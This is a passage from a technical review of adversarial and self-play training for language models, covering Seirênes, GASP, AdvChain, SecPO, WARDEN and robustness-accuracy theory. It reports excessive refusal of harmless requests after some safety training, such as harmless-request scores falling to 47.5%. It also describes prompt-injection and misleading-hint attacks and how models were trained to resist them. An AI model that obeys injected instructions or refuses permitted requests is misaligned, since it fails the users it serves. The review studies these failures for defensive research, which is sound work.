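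OLMo did worse after reinforcement learning than before with every inserted task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training rewards persistence, even on the wrong task. But the inserted text also contains an instruction, and instructions alone did similar damage in their tests of other models. Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Redux fell from 84.0% to 1.6% when the inserted text contained an instruction but no reasoning task. The OLMo result may therefore have more to do with following inserted instructions than with being distracted by an irrelevant detail like the short pencils.

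This result also comes from a single pair of models, and there is evidence against it. *Mat-Pref* (2026) tested models on questions about inorganic materials with the distractors arranged in different ways. Adding ordinary GRPO after supervised fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the lenient and strict scores across these arrangements from 24.0 to 14.3 points.

For changes of wording, the clearest case comes from models that read images as well as text. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, trained two such models and tested them with the prompt template used in training and with other templates that meant the same. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B over seven benchmarks:

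| Training | Training template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| GRPO | 52.2% | 49.2% |
| GRPO with five templates | 51.5% | 50.4% |
| Prompt-invariant training (PIRL) | 52.8% | 52.7% |

GRPO's entire gain disappeared when the template changed. Tang and colleagues call this the prompt-robustness gap. The gap was smaller in the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, where GRPO lost 1.3 points and PIRL lost 0.5.

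PIRL addresses two causes. One is that an ordinary reward requires both the right answer and the right format. If the prompt asks for the answer in a box, an unboxed 38 and a boxed 33 both earn zero on the pencil problem. Suppose a share $p_f$ of responses has the right format, a share $p_c$ has the right answer, and the two are independent. Then the share of the variation in reward that reflects correctness is

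$$\frac{1-p_c}{1-p_f\,p_c}.$$

With $p_c = 0.6$, this is 87% when nine in ten responses are well formatted and 57% when half of them are. PIRL instead gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a response without a readable answer, plus a small score for meaning. This separates wrong answers from unreadable ones, but an unboxed 38 now scores lower than a boxed 33, even though its arithmetic is better.

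The other cause is that training covers few prompt wordings. PIRL draws each prompt from five templates and then searches for a small shift in the instruction's embeddings that lowers the reward. It also adds a consistency loss like the one in virtual adversarial training. The search doesn't change the question or the image, so it cannot obscure details the answer depends on, such as whether there are 8 or 9 pencils.

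How much the search contributes is unclear. When the templates were switched on exam questions, GRPO's score fell by 2.3 points, full PIRL's rose by 0.6 points, and the score of PIRL without the search did not change. Tang and colleagues treat differences below about 1.5 points as inconclusive, so the varied templates and the new reward could account for the whole improvement over GRPO.

### Misleading hints: Seirênes

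Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, named after the Sirens of Greek myth, give the opponent a larger role. It writes hints in ordinary language, and it learns from their success. One model plays both the opponent and the solver, under different prompts. Each problem goes through three rounds:

1. The solver attempts the original problem eight times.
2. The opponent writes two misleading hints.
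3. The solver attempts the problem eight times with each hint, and a program checks the results against the original answer.

If $\hat p(q)$ is the success rate on problem $q$ and $\hat p(q,h)$ is the rate with hint $h$, the opponent's reward is

$$R(h)=\hat p(q)-\hat p(q,h).$$

Suppose the opponent adds this hint to the pencil problem: "Since short pencils wear out sooner, it is natural to leave them out of the count." The solver succeeds in 7 of 8 attempts without the hint and 3 of 8 with it, so the reward for the hint is 0.875 − 0.375 = 0.5. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, because the reward for a hint with no effect would average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.17.

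The opponent's reward is the solver's clean success rate minus its success rate with the hint, so the opponent gets little reward on problems that are already too hard for the solver. If the solver succeeds on only 1 of 8 clean attempts, no hint can earn more than 0.125. A hint that helps the solver earns a negative reward.

The three rounds produce three kinds of training signal:

| Update stream | Result in the example | Signal |
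|---|---|---|
| Clean attempts | 7 of 8 right | +0.38 for each right attempt, −2.65 for the wrong one |
| Hint | Success falls from 7 to 3 of 8 | +0.5 for the words of the hint |
| Attempts with the hint | 3 of 8 right | +1.29 for each right attempt, −0.77 for each wrong one |

The first and last streams use GRPO, each within its own group of eight. The middle stream uses a simpler rule that works with only two hints: it multiplies the reward by the gradient of the hint's log-probability. This update changes the probability of the hint's words and never reinforces the failed solutions, so the model cannot earn the opponent's reward by solving badly on purpose.

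All three streams update the same weights, but each has its own queue. The program discards data without a training signal, such as groups in which every attempt succeeded, and updates the model whenever a queue is full. Pooling the data would mix rewards with different meanings, because a success rate of 3 in 8 is poor for the solver but good for the opponent.

Like training with cross-entropy alone, this method can make answers more consistent without comparing the model's outputs with and without the hint. In the inner search, the opponent gradually learns what kind of text misleads the solver and applies this to new problems, whereas projected gradient descent starts from scratch on every input.

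The opponent learns to write hints that are typically half true. In one problem, someone places six numbered stickers on a die one at a time, and each new sticker covers any already on that face. The hint repeats the given fact that all the even-numbered stickers are visible, then cites symmetry instead of doing the calculation and gives the answer as 4. The correct answer is 29. Hints written by the trained 4-billion-parameter model also lowered the average accuracy of two much stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 by 3.9 points and Google's Gemini 3 Flash by 5.2.

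The opponent is instructed to give plausible hints, but its reward does not depend on whether a hint changes the problem. The sentence "Maya also loses five pencils" would make 33 the right answer, and the opponent would still get the full reward when the solver answered 33. Training would then teach the solver to ignore relevant information. *DUEL* (2026), a self-play method for questions about images, adds a penalty that keeps the opponent's changes small, but even a small change can alter the answer, as the change from 8 to 9 pencils shows.

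### What Seirênes gained

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems and tested them without hints on seven benchmarks, most of them drawn from competitions. They gave DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, the same training budget:

| Model | Before training | DAPO | Seirênes | Gain from Seirênes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47.8% | 52.1% | 58.0% | 10.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 17.4% | 22.9% | 9.1 points |
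| Qwen3-30B | 56.7% | 60.1% | 63.9% | 7.2 points |

Ordinary reinforcement learning would have produced part of each gain. Seirênes scored 3.8 to 5.9 points higher than DAPO, and another GRPO variant came within 4.3 points of Seirênes on the 4-billion-parameter model. Memorized solutions are unlikely to explain the gains, since accuracy also rose on two 2026 competitions held after the models' release.

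The extra attempts don't explain Seirênes's advantage either. Seirênes makes 24 attempts per problem, 8 clean and 16 with hints. When DAPO also made 24 attempts, all clean, it still scored lower after 40 hours on the same hardware, though Zhang and colleagues tracked only one competition. Hints can make the solver sometimes fail a problem it always gets right without them, so the problem provides a training signal for GRPO again.

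The evidence on robustness is more mixed. Gemini 3 Flash added distracting text to three sets of questions, and Zhang and colleagues measured how much the performance of Qwen3-4B deteriorated:

| Questions | Deterioration before training | Deterioration after Seirênes |
|---|---|---|
| GSMIR (grade-school problems with irrelevant sentences) | 2.96 | 3.05 |
| MMLU-Perturb (general knowledge) | 9.39 | 4.91 |
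| OpenBookQA-Perturb (elementary science) | 19.03 | 16.21 |

The model improved on general knowledge even though it had trained only on mathematics. But the training made no difference on GSMIR, the test most like the pencil problem. The model was already hard to distract on such problems, so it had little room to improve.

Accuracy on MATH-Perturb, which changes the mathematics of competition problems as well as their wording, rose from 83.9% to 88.2%. The model also improved on unaltered problems, so this increase may reflect better mathematical skill more than greater stability. The robustness tests compare Seirênes with the untrained model and with three methods that train on helpful hints, but not with DAPO, so they do not show how much ordinary reinforcement learning would have improved stability.

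The hints are also much larger than small input changes. The opponent may write up to 2,048 tokens, while a typo changes one or two. Training against long, deceptive arguments could help with small changes if both cause errors through the same weakness. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a small change can lead the model to choose the wrong one without any deception.

### Repairing a corrupted chain of thought: GASP

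The opponent can also attack the solver's reasoning directly. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called GASP. It starts from problems that the model solved in all four attempts, so a later failure is probably due to the attack. It takes a correct chain of thought, cuts it off at the start or after 25%, 50% or 75% of its length, and has the opponent rewrite the next tenth or so. The solver must then continue from the rewritten text.

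In the pencil problem, the opponent might change "6 × 8 = 48" to "6 × 8 = 42". If the solver uses this result, it subtracts 10 and answers 32. The opponent gets one point if the solver's final answer is wrong; otherwise the solver gets the point. Both roles again use the same weights, and training alternates between five updates for one role and five for the other.

GRPO has trouble with this task if the solver almost never recovers. When the probability of recovery is $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains at least one success with probability

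$$1-(1-p)^G.$$

With $p = 0.001$ and the 64 attempts that Li and colleagues used, the chance of at least one success in a group is only 6%, so 94% of groups would give the model no training signal. A group with a single success isn't much better, because that success has an advantage of $\sqrt{63}$, or 7.9, while each failure has −0.13, so one possibly lucky attempt dominates the update.

GASP therefore has the model write its own repairs. The model sees the correct and the corrupted passage side by side and writes a few sentences that could follow the corrupted one, such as "Wait, 6 × 8 is 48, so Maya starts with 48 pencils." Training then makes this repair more probable when the model sees only the corrupted passage. With $s$ for the problem and the chain up to the end of the corruption, and $w$ for the repair, the solver maximizes

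$$J_{\text{GRPO}}+\lambda\log\pi_\theta(w\,|\,s),$$

where $\pi_\theta(w\,|\,s)$ is the probability that the model writes $w$ after $s$. The weight $\lambda$ is at most 0.07 and falls to zero towards the end of training, when the solver recovers often enough for GRPO to work alone.

A stronger model could write the repairs, but Li and colleagues argue that the model's own are better training material. By their calculation, the benefit of one update is roughly proportional to

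$$\pi_\theta(w\,|\,s)\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(w\,|\,s)\rVert^2 ,$$

so if the gradients are similar in size, a repair that the model already finds likely helps more. The argument neglects the effect of the update on all other texts, which is hard to justify. Even if the model gives each token of a 50-token repair a probability of 0.8, the probability of the whole repair is about one in 70,000. Most of the benefit must come from making similar repairs more likely, which the formula leaves out.

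The experiments support the conclusion better than the formula does. Li and colleagues trained on the MATH collection and tested on the easier problems of GSM8K, with GPT-5 writing the corruptions for the test. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Clean problems | Corrupted chains, reliably solved problems | Corrupted chains, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 14.7% | 7.2% |
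| Self-play without repairs | 87.3% | 44.4% | 34.4% |
| Self-play with GPT-5's repairs | 89.9% | 66.9% | 46.4% |
| Self-play with the model's own repairs (GASP) | 93.7% | 98.7% | 85.7% |

The 98.7% covers only problems that the model solves in all four clean attempts. The last column is the fairer measure, and it still shows a large gain. The corruption lowered accuracy by 78 points before training and by 8 points after GASP. Three smaller models improved in the same way.

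*Contextual Drag* (2026) also found that rewarding the final answer is not enough. When it trained models to solve competition problems with a flawed draft in the prompt, GRPO with a reward for the final answer did worse than supervised fine-tuning on examples in which sound reasoning follows the draft. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) keeps reinforcement learning but also rewards reasoning that draws on the useful information in a noisy prompt.

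GASP's starting scores are surprisingly low, given that von Recum and colleagues found nearly perfect recovery in most of their reasoning models after inserting a wrong step. GASP's corruptions cover more text, and their errors are well hidden. Li and colleagues also capped responses at 1,024 tokens during training, which may leave too little room to recheck a step and recalculate. If the tests used a similar cap, part of the improvement would come from learning to recover in fewer tokens.

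The low scores are also hard to reconcile with the claim that successes are too rare for GRPO. If every problem had a 14.7% chance of recovery, nearly every group of 64 would contain several successes. Successes would be rare only if they were concentrated on a few problems, or if the model's own corruptions of MATH problems were much harder to recover from than GPT-5's corruptions of GSM8K problems.

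Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K problems with altered words, sentence structure or meaning rose from 53.6% to 89.8%, although training had corrupted only chains of thought. Self-play with GPT-5's repairs reached 89.0%, so the source of the repairs made little difference for this kind of change. Some of the increase reflects better mathematics, since accuracy on unaltered problems rose by 8.8 points, but the accuracy lost to the alterations also fell, from 31.3 points to 3.9.

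### Does the opponent have to keep learning?

A fixed set of misleading prompts is easier to produce and check than a learning opponent. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues tested this alternative with two sets of hints written before training, one by Qwen3-4B itself and one by Gemini 3 Flash. Both sets improved on clean reinforcement learning, and both fell short of Seirênes. The researchers also counted the training steps at which hints lowered the solver's success rate by more than 5 points:

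| Source of hints | Steps 1–103 | Steps 104–206 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from Qwen3-4B | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| Fixed, from Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Learning opponent | 18.4% | 20.4% |

The fixed hints became much less effective as the solver learned to deal with them, while the learning opponent's hints stayed effective. But the opponent's hints passed the 5-point mark at only about a fifth of the steps, so they had only a mild effect for most of the training.

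Besides continuing to learn, the opponent in Seirênes was rewarded for misleading successfully, while the fixed hints came from models that were only asked to mislead. That reward may be why the learning opponent was already ahead in the first half. Freezing a trained opponent and reusing its hints would show how much of the lead depends on continued learning.

GASP offers a different comparison. Li and colleagues replaced the learning opponent with one that received no updates, and then with GPT-5. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on all GSM8K problems:

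| Opponent during training | Corrupted chains | Reworded problems |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without updates as opponent | 40.2% | 79.8% |
| GPT-5 | 83.0% | 89.5% |
| The model itself, learning | 85.7% | 89.8% |

Training against GPT-5, which did not learn from the solver's mistakes, worked almost as well as training against an opponent that did. GPT-5 had an advantage because it also wrote the corruptions for the test. Still, an opponent that is strong from the start seems able to replace one that improves. This may not hold in general, because hints from Gemini 3 Flash had less effect than Qwen3-4B's own, even though Gemini is a much stronger model.

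Training on a fixed collection can also work when the test resembles it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 5,100 good responses to prompts with inserted tasks, then on 1,500 pairs of a good and a bad response. Average accuracy on MMLU-Redux with inserted tasks rose from 4.5% to 57.8%, still well below the original 84.0% without them. Nearly all of the gain came from the first stage, which alone raised accuracy to 55.8%. The test used the same five kinds of inserted task as the training data, so it does not show how well the model would perform on a new kind.

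### Learning from mistakes and their correction: AdvChain

In *AdvChain*, a paper on safety, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) also use a fixed collection, but they put the misleading text inside the chain of thought. They argue that models trained only on flawless refusals never learn to recover from a bad step, so a small lapse can grow until the model complies with a harmful request, and needless caution can grow until it refuses a harmless one. They call this the snowball effect.

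The evidence for this drift from safe to harmful reasoning is limited. GPT-4o rated each reasoning step from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful), and the ratings rose from below 1.5 at the start to above 4 in many of the last steps. But the researchers had selected chains that began safely and ended in a harmful answer, so the ratings had to rise. The ratings show how the drift proceeds in such chains, but not how common it is.

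AdvChain trains a model on 1,000 examples that a stronger model rewrote. In 800 of them, the reasoning starts to justify a harmful request, then points out the danger and returns to a refusal. In the other 200, it starts to refuse a harmless request, then points out the mistake. An arithmetic version of this pattern might read "6 × 8 = 42. That is wrong. 6 × 8 = 48."

AdvChain trains the model to write the whole chain, including the mistake. GASP avoids this by treating the corrupted passage as part of the input and training only on what follows. AdvChain is also not adversarial training in the strict sense, because the mistakes weren't chosen for their effect on the current model.

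To test recovery, Zhu and colleagues inserted a harmful turn into 150 safe reasoning chains and had each model continue. DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small version of R1, went on to a harmful answer in 74.7% of cases before AdvChain training and 9.3% after it. STAR-1, which trains on the same number of flawless refusals, lowered the rate only to 54.7%. On one test, STAR-1 also raised the share of harmless prompts the model refused from 16.8% to 42.0%, while AdvChain raised it only to 18.0%.

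The test favours AdvChain because a stronger model produced the inserted turns with much the same kind of rewriting used to create the training examples. Accuracy rose from 92.8% to 93.4% on MATH500 and fell from 51.3% to 49.3% on the harder AIME 2024. Both sets contained undisturbed problems, so the scores show that the model kept most of its mathematical skill, but they don't measure whether it would now notice a corrupted step such as "6 × 8 = 42".

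## What does the training cost in capability and computation?

AdvChain left a model's mathematical ability nearly intact, but adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) measured clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 95.2% after ordinary training, 87.3% after training with Mądry and colleagues' objective, and 84.0% after training with TRADES. Many papers omit the score for ordinary training. Without it, as *VanillaBench* (2026) points out, a reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% cannot tell whether adversarial training lowered accuracy by 2 points or 10.

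### A conflict built into the data

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem in which robustness requires some loss of accuracy. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p = 0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta = 3/\sqrt d$.

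With 10,000 weak features, $\eta$ is 0.03, and the sign of any one of them matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Their average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when noise pushes it more than three standard deviations toward the wrong side of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time.

An opponent who can shift every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$ can shift each weak feature against the label. This moves the mean of their average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the same classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature has size 1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

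No mixture of the two gets the best of both. In clean data, the strong feature and the weak average disagree about 5% of the time, and the average is right. Under attack they disagree about 95% of the time, and the strong feature is right. The disagreements look the same in both cases, so a classifier has to settle them in the same way. If it sides with the strong feature in a share $q$ of them, and the rare errors of the average are ignored, its clean accuracy is $1-(1-p)q$ and its robust accuracy is $pq$:

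| Share of disagreements settled by the strong feature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 99% | 19% |
| 80% | 96% | 76% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues' theorem covers every possible classifier. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, robust accuracy against shifts of $2\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

which is $19\delta$ when $p = 0.95$. More data does not help, because the limit comes from the distribution itself.

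### When the perturbation keeps the answer

The attack in this model changes the meaning of the input. Someone who knew the distribution and saw a strong feature of +1 and an average of −0.03 across the weak features should conclude that the label is −1. The opponent has changed the best evidence about the label, much as replacing 8 with 9 changes the pencil problem, but robust accuracy is still measured against the old label.

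Raghunathan and colleagues instead consider perturbations that leave the probability of each answer unchanged. They argue that a classifier can then be both accurate and robust, since people still recognize a photograph after an imperceptible change. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument. They note that models outscore people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile features that people ignore. They add that a network may rely on such features even if a robust alternative exists.

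Harmless perturbations can still reduce accuracy when data are scarce. Raghunathan and colleagues show this with linear regression on three inputs, and a few numbers make the effect visible. Suppose the true rule is $y = x_1 + x_3$ and the only training example is $(0,0,1)$ with $y = 1$. A learner that picks the smallest weights that fit will choose $(0,0,1)$, which is wrong about $x_1$ and right about $x_2$. Now add the correctly labelled example $(1,1,0)$ with $y = 1$. The smallest weights that fit both are $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$. If $x_1^2$ averages 1, $x_2^2$ averages 10 and the inputs are uncorrelated, the expected squared error rises from 1 to

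$$1\times 0.5^2 + 10\times 0.5^2 = 2.75.$$

The new example is correct, but the learner spreads its effect over both inputs, and the input that varies more now has an error. A third example, $(1,0,0)$ with $y = 1$, would determine all three weights and reduce the error to zero.

On this account, the drop in clean accuracy should shrink as training data increase, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues had reported the opposite trend: adversarial training helped clean accuracy when examples were few, especially on handwritten digits, and hurt it when they were many. Both trends could be parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues describe parallel work by Min and colleagues (2020) in which the drop from training against a weak adversary first grows with the amount of data and then disappears, while the drop from training against an adversary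 strong enough to change the true answer persists.

The proposed remedy is robust self-training. An ordinary network labels a large collection of unlabelled inputs, and a new network then trains on both sets, with the adversarial loss and the ordinary one. For noise-free linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this never increases the clean error and makes the robust error equal to it. Deep networks did not do quite so well, even with 500,000 extra photographs:

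| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra photographs | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Mądry and colleagues' objective | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| The same, with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| The same, with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |
| Extra photographs used only for a consistency loss | 83.2% | 56.5% |

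The extra photographs also improve ordinary training, so the fair baseline is its 96.4% accuracy with them. Robust self-training with Mądry and colleagues' objective is still 4.6 points less accurate than that, but the gap is 7.9 points without the extra data.

The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the type of perturbation. When the same researchers trained a model on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each photograph, its clean accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training. Accuracy under the worst rotation and shift rose from 0.2% to 73.9%.

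### Conditions for a free lunch

In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) later made the conditions more precise for classes that follow normal distributions. When two classes are equally common, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust, but when one class is more common than the other, no classifier is best at both.

Suppose 90% of inputs are centred on −1 and 10% on +1, both with standard deviation 1, and an opponent can move an input by 0.5. The most accurate classifier assigns inputs above 1.10 to the rare class, and the most robust one uses a threshold of 2.20. Clean accuracy falls from 93.0% to 91.1%, while accuracy under attack rises from 87.8% to 90.1%. Clean accuracy on the rare class falls much further than overall clean accuracy, from 46% to 12%.

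*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between the directions in which an attacker can change the input. In its linear model, training can defend against changes in some directions without losing accuracy, but defending against changes in others reduces accuracy.

A more general condition concerns smoothness. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, proves for squared error and for cross-entropy that any predictor $f$ satisfies

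$$R(f)+R_\varepsilon(f)\;\ge\;\tfrac16\,\mathbb{E}\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert_1^2,$$

where $R$ is the clean loss and $R_\varepsilon$ the loss under attack. If every accurate predictor changes sharply within the budget, robustness must cost accuracy. This matters for arithmetic. An embedding budget large enough to turn 8 pencils into 9 includes points where a correct solver has to change its answer, so training for stability there works against accuracy. If the perturbations only rename Maya, a perfect solver never changes its answer, the right side is zero, and the bound permits both losses to be zero.

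*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) shows that a sufficiently flexible classifier has to give up little accuracy to be robust. The distance between its most robust decision boundary and its most accurate one is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$ if the most accurate boundary is smooth, and to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if it has corners. With finite data, the guarantee requires a number of examples that grows like $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $C$ is between 1.5 and 3. For ten inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is between $10^{15}$ and $10^{30}$ examples. Embeddings have thousands of coordinates, so the result offers language model developers little practical reassurance.

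### Losses in language models

In recent experiments on language models, adversarial training caused anything from no measurable loss of capability to a severe one. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to ignore prompt injections and tried several ways of making the injections harder to resist. In one, they inserted ten adjustable embeddings into the injected text and searched for values that made the model obey it. In another, a second language model proposed new wordings, a third judged how well they worked, and the best of 240 became the training example.

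All the versions below used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a good response more probable relative to a bad one while keeping the model close to its starting point. The average covers six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, including GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test:

| Injections in training | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | Average of six | Success of fixed attacks |
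|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.5% | 82.9% | 46.9% | 98.1% |
| Fixed text | 46.7% | 84.4% | 47.3% | 1.8% |
| Text found by search | 46.2% | 82.6% | 47.1% | 2.3% |
| Embeddings at random places, 5 steps | 45.3% | 82.6% | 48.2% | 7.0% |
| Embeddings at random places, 10 steps | 40.4% | 79.8% | 43.9% | 4.4% |
| Embeddings between sentences, 5 steps | 45.2% | 83.0% | 48.1% | 3.3% |
| Embeddings between sentences, 10 steps | 25.9% | 69.7% | 38.4% | 2.2% |
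| Embeddings at the end, 5 steps | 46.7% | 83.5% | 46.4% | 4.4% |
| Embeddings at the end, 10 steps | 38.9% | 80.4% | 43.0% | 2.2% |

Five search steps did little harm to capability on average, but ten did harm in every position, most of all between sentences, where MMLU-Pro fell to 25.9% and GSM8K to 69.7%. With the optimizer the researchers used, each step can move every coordinate by roughly 0.0005, so ten steps reach about twice as far as five. The extra harm may therefore come as much from a larger perturbation as from a better search. The lost capability also brought no advantage in robustness, since training on fixed text gave lower attack success than any of the embedding versions.

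The search over text was much more thorough, and training with it barely lowered scores on these benchmarks. After this training, attacks using a new search with up to 800 attempts per example succeeded 29.2% of the time, compared with 89.1% after training on fixed text.

Chen and colleagues then changed the loss to remove a conflict between safety and usefulness. With $x$ as the clean prompt, $x'$ as the prompt with the injection, $y_w$ as the good response, $y_l$ as the bad one and $\pi_0$ as the starting model, the SecPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$ with

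$$m=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\,|\,x')}{\pi_0(y_w\,|\,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\,|\,x')}{\pi_0(y_l\,|\,x)},$$

where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. Ordinary DPO has $x'$ in the denominators too, which ties the new model to the old model's response to the injection, the very behaviour that training should remove. With $x$ there, the reference is the old model's response to the clean prompt, as in bias-augmented consistency training. Attack success fell further, to 12.3%, and the benchmark average was 47.5%.

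The larger Qwen3.6-27B averaged 88.9% before training and 89.1% after. There may be a small loss in arithmetic that these averages don't show. GSM8K scores fell from 82.9% to 81.3% for Llama and from 97.3% to 96.4% for Qwen, though both changes are within the margin of error.

### Concentrating on the hardest examples

Another way to improve the exchange is to change which examples count most. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, do this with a method called WARDEN, which replaces the average loss over a batch with

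$$\tau\log\Big(\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}e^{L_i/\tau}\Big).$$

Each example's weight in the update is then proportional to $e^{L_i/\tau}$. In a batch with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, the hardest example gets 25% of the weight under ordinary averaging, 29% at $\tau = 10$ and 71% at $\tau = 1$. WARDEN either learns $\tau$ during training or solves for it in each batch.

The researchers added WARDEN to three methods that train models to refuse harmful requests. CAT perturbs embeddings and includes ordinary conversations to preserve usefulness. CAPO perturbs embeddings without such data and relies on staying close to the original model. MixAT combines changes to the text with changes to the embeddings. The table gives attack success averaged over four kinds of attack, accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU, and the score on 40 harmless requests:

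| Model and method | Attack success | MMLU | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, no defence | 85.6% | 59.1% | 100% |
| CAT | 7.5% | 57.1% | 90% |
| CAT with WARDEN (learned $\tau$) | 3.9% | 56.7% | 100% |
| CAPO | 22.6% | 58.2% | 97.5% |
| CAPO with WARDEN (solved $\tau$) | 12.1% | 56.5% | 47.5% |
| MixAT | 1.3% | 57.5% | 97.5% |
| MixAT with WARDEN (learned $\tau$) | 0% | 57.4% | 100% |
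| Llama 3 8B, no defence | 5.0% | 64.9% | 100% |
| CAT | 6.3% | 64.2% | 100% |
| CAT with WARDEN (learned $\tau$) | 0% | 63.6% | 65% |
| CAT with WARDEN (solved $\tau$) | 4.5% | 64.0% | 100% |
| MixAT with WARDEN (learned $\tau$) | 1.3% | 63.5% | 100% |

Adversarial training reduces knowledge only slightly, lowering MMLU scores by at most 2.6 points. Excessive refusal is a more serious problem. On Zephyr, WARDEN roughly halved the attack success that remained after CAPO, but the score on harmless requests fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. Safety scores don't reveal this problem, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, and multiple-choice knowledge tests barely detect it.

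WARDEN lowers attack success more reliably than it preserves usefulness. Across the four models Zhang and colleagues tested, the average usefulness score rose in 9 of the 16 WARDEN versions and fell in 7, relative to the same method without WARDEN. The score is based on only 40 harmless requests, so a single refusal changes it by 2.5 points. Many of these differences therefore mean little, but the drops to 47.5% and 65% are too large to dismiss this way.

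### Why self-play reports gains

Seirênes and GASP raised accuracy on unaltered problems. Part of the gain comes from additional reinforcement learning, since DAPO also raised accuracy. Three features of their design may account for the rest, though most of the evidence for each comes from research that doesn't use self-play.

Seirênes also trains on clean problems, which should protect clean accuracy. The image study *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) varied how often training used unperturbed images. Doubling their weight raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.1% to 92.8% in a smaller network and from 94.2% to 94.6% in a larger one. Under the strongest attack, accuracy rose by 1.4 points in the smaller network and fell by 1.6 in the larger. These effects are small, and Tsipras and colleagues saw clean accuracy decline even when they mixed natural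 examples into every batch. GASP's solver also improved on clean problems, although it was trained on corrupted chains.

The opponents write readable text, so the solver learns to handle prompts that someone could actually send. Chen and colleagues' comparison comes closest to testing the effect of readability, because it kept the same model and DPO loss while moving the search from embeddings to text. However, the two searches also differed in length, method and strength, so readability may not explain why the model kept its abilities.

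The reward requires a correct answer, so a solver that gives the same wrong answer to every version earns nothing. A model trained to refuse, by contrast, can satisfy much of its objective by refusing too often. In an ablation by Raghunathan and colleagues, TRADES had a clean accuracy of 83.2% when it used the extra photographs only for a consistency loss, and 89.7% when the loss also included the ordinary network's labels for those photographs. Those labels are not always correct, but they train the new network to match the predictions of a more accurate one.

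The self-play comparisons described earlier varied the opponent, the source of the hints and the source of the repairs. They did not remove the clean problems, replace the text with embeddings or reward agreement alone, so all three explanations remain untested for self-play.

### What a run costs

A forward pass computes a model's output, and a backward pass computes the gradients. If the forward pass takes one unit of computation per token, the backward pass takes about two, one to carry the gradient back through the layers and one to compute the weight gradient. A search over embeddings does not need the weight gradient, so each search step takes two units per token, compared with three for a training pass.

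Consider a hypothetical run on 100,000 problems with a 7-billion-parameter model. Each problem has 100 tokens, each solution has 400, and a misleading hint has 200. One unit takes about 14 billion operations, and each GPU performs 200 trillion operations per second:

| Approach | Work per problem | Units per problem | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 1,500 | 3 |
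| Fixed rewording with a consistency loss | 2 forward and 2 backward passes | 3,000 | 6 |
| Virtual adversarial training, 1 search step | 3 forward and 3 backward passes | 4,000 | 8 |
| Embedding search, 10 steps | 11 forward and 11 backward passes | 11,500 | 22 |
| GRPO | 8 attempts, written and trained on | 16,000 | 31 |
| Self-play in the style of Seirênes | 24 attempts and 2 hints | 63,200 | 123 |
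| Text search in the style of SecPO | 240 responses, then 1 training pass | 121,500 | 236 |
| Reuse of saved perturbations | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 1,500 | 3 |

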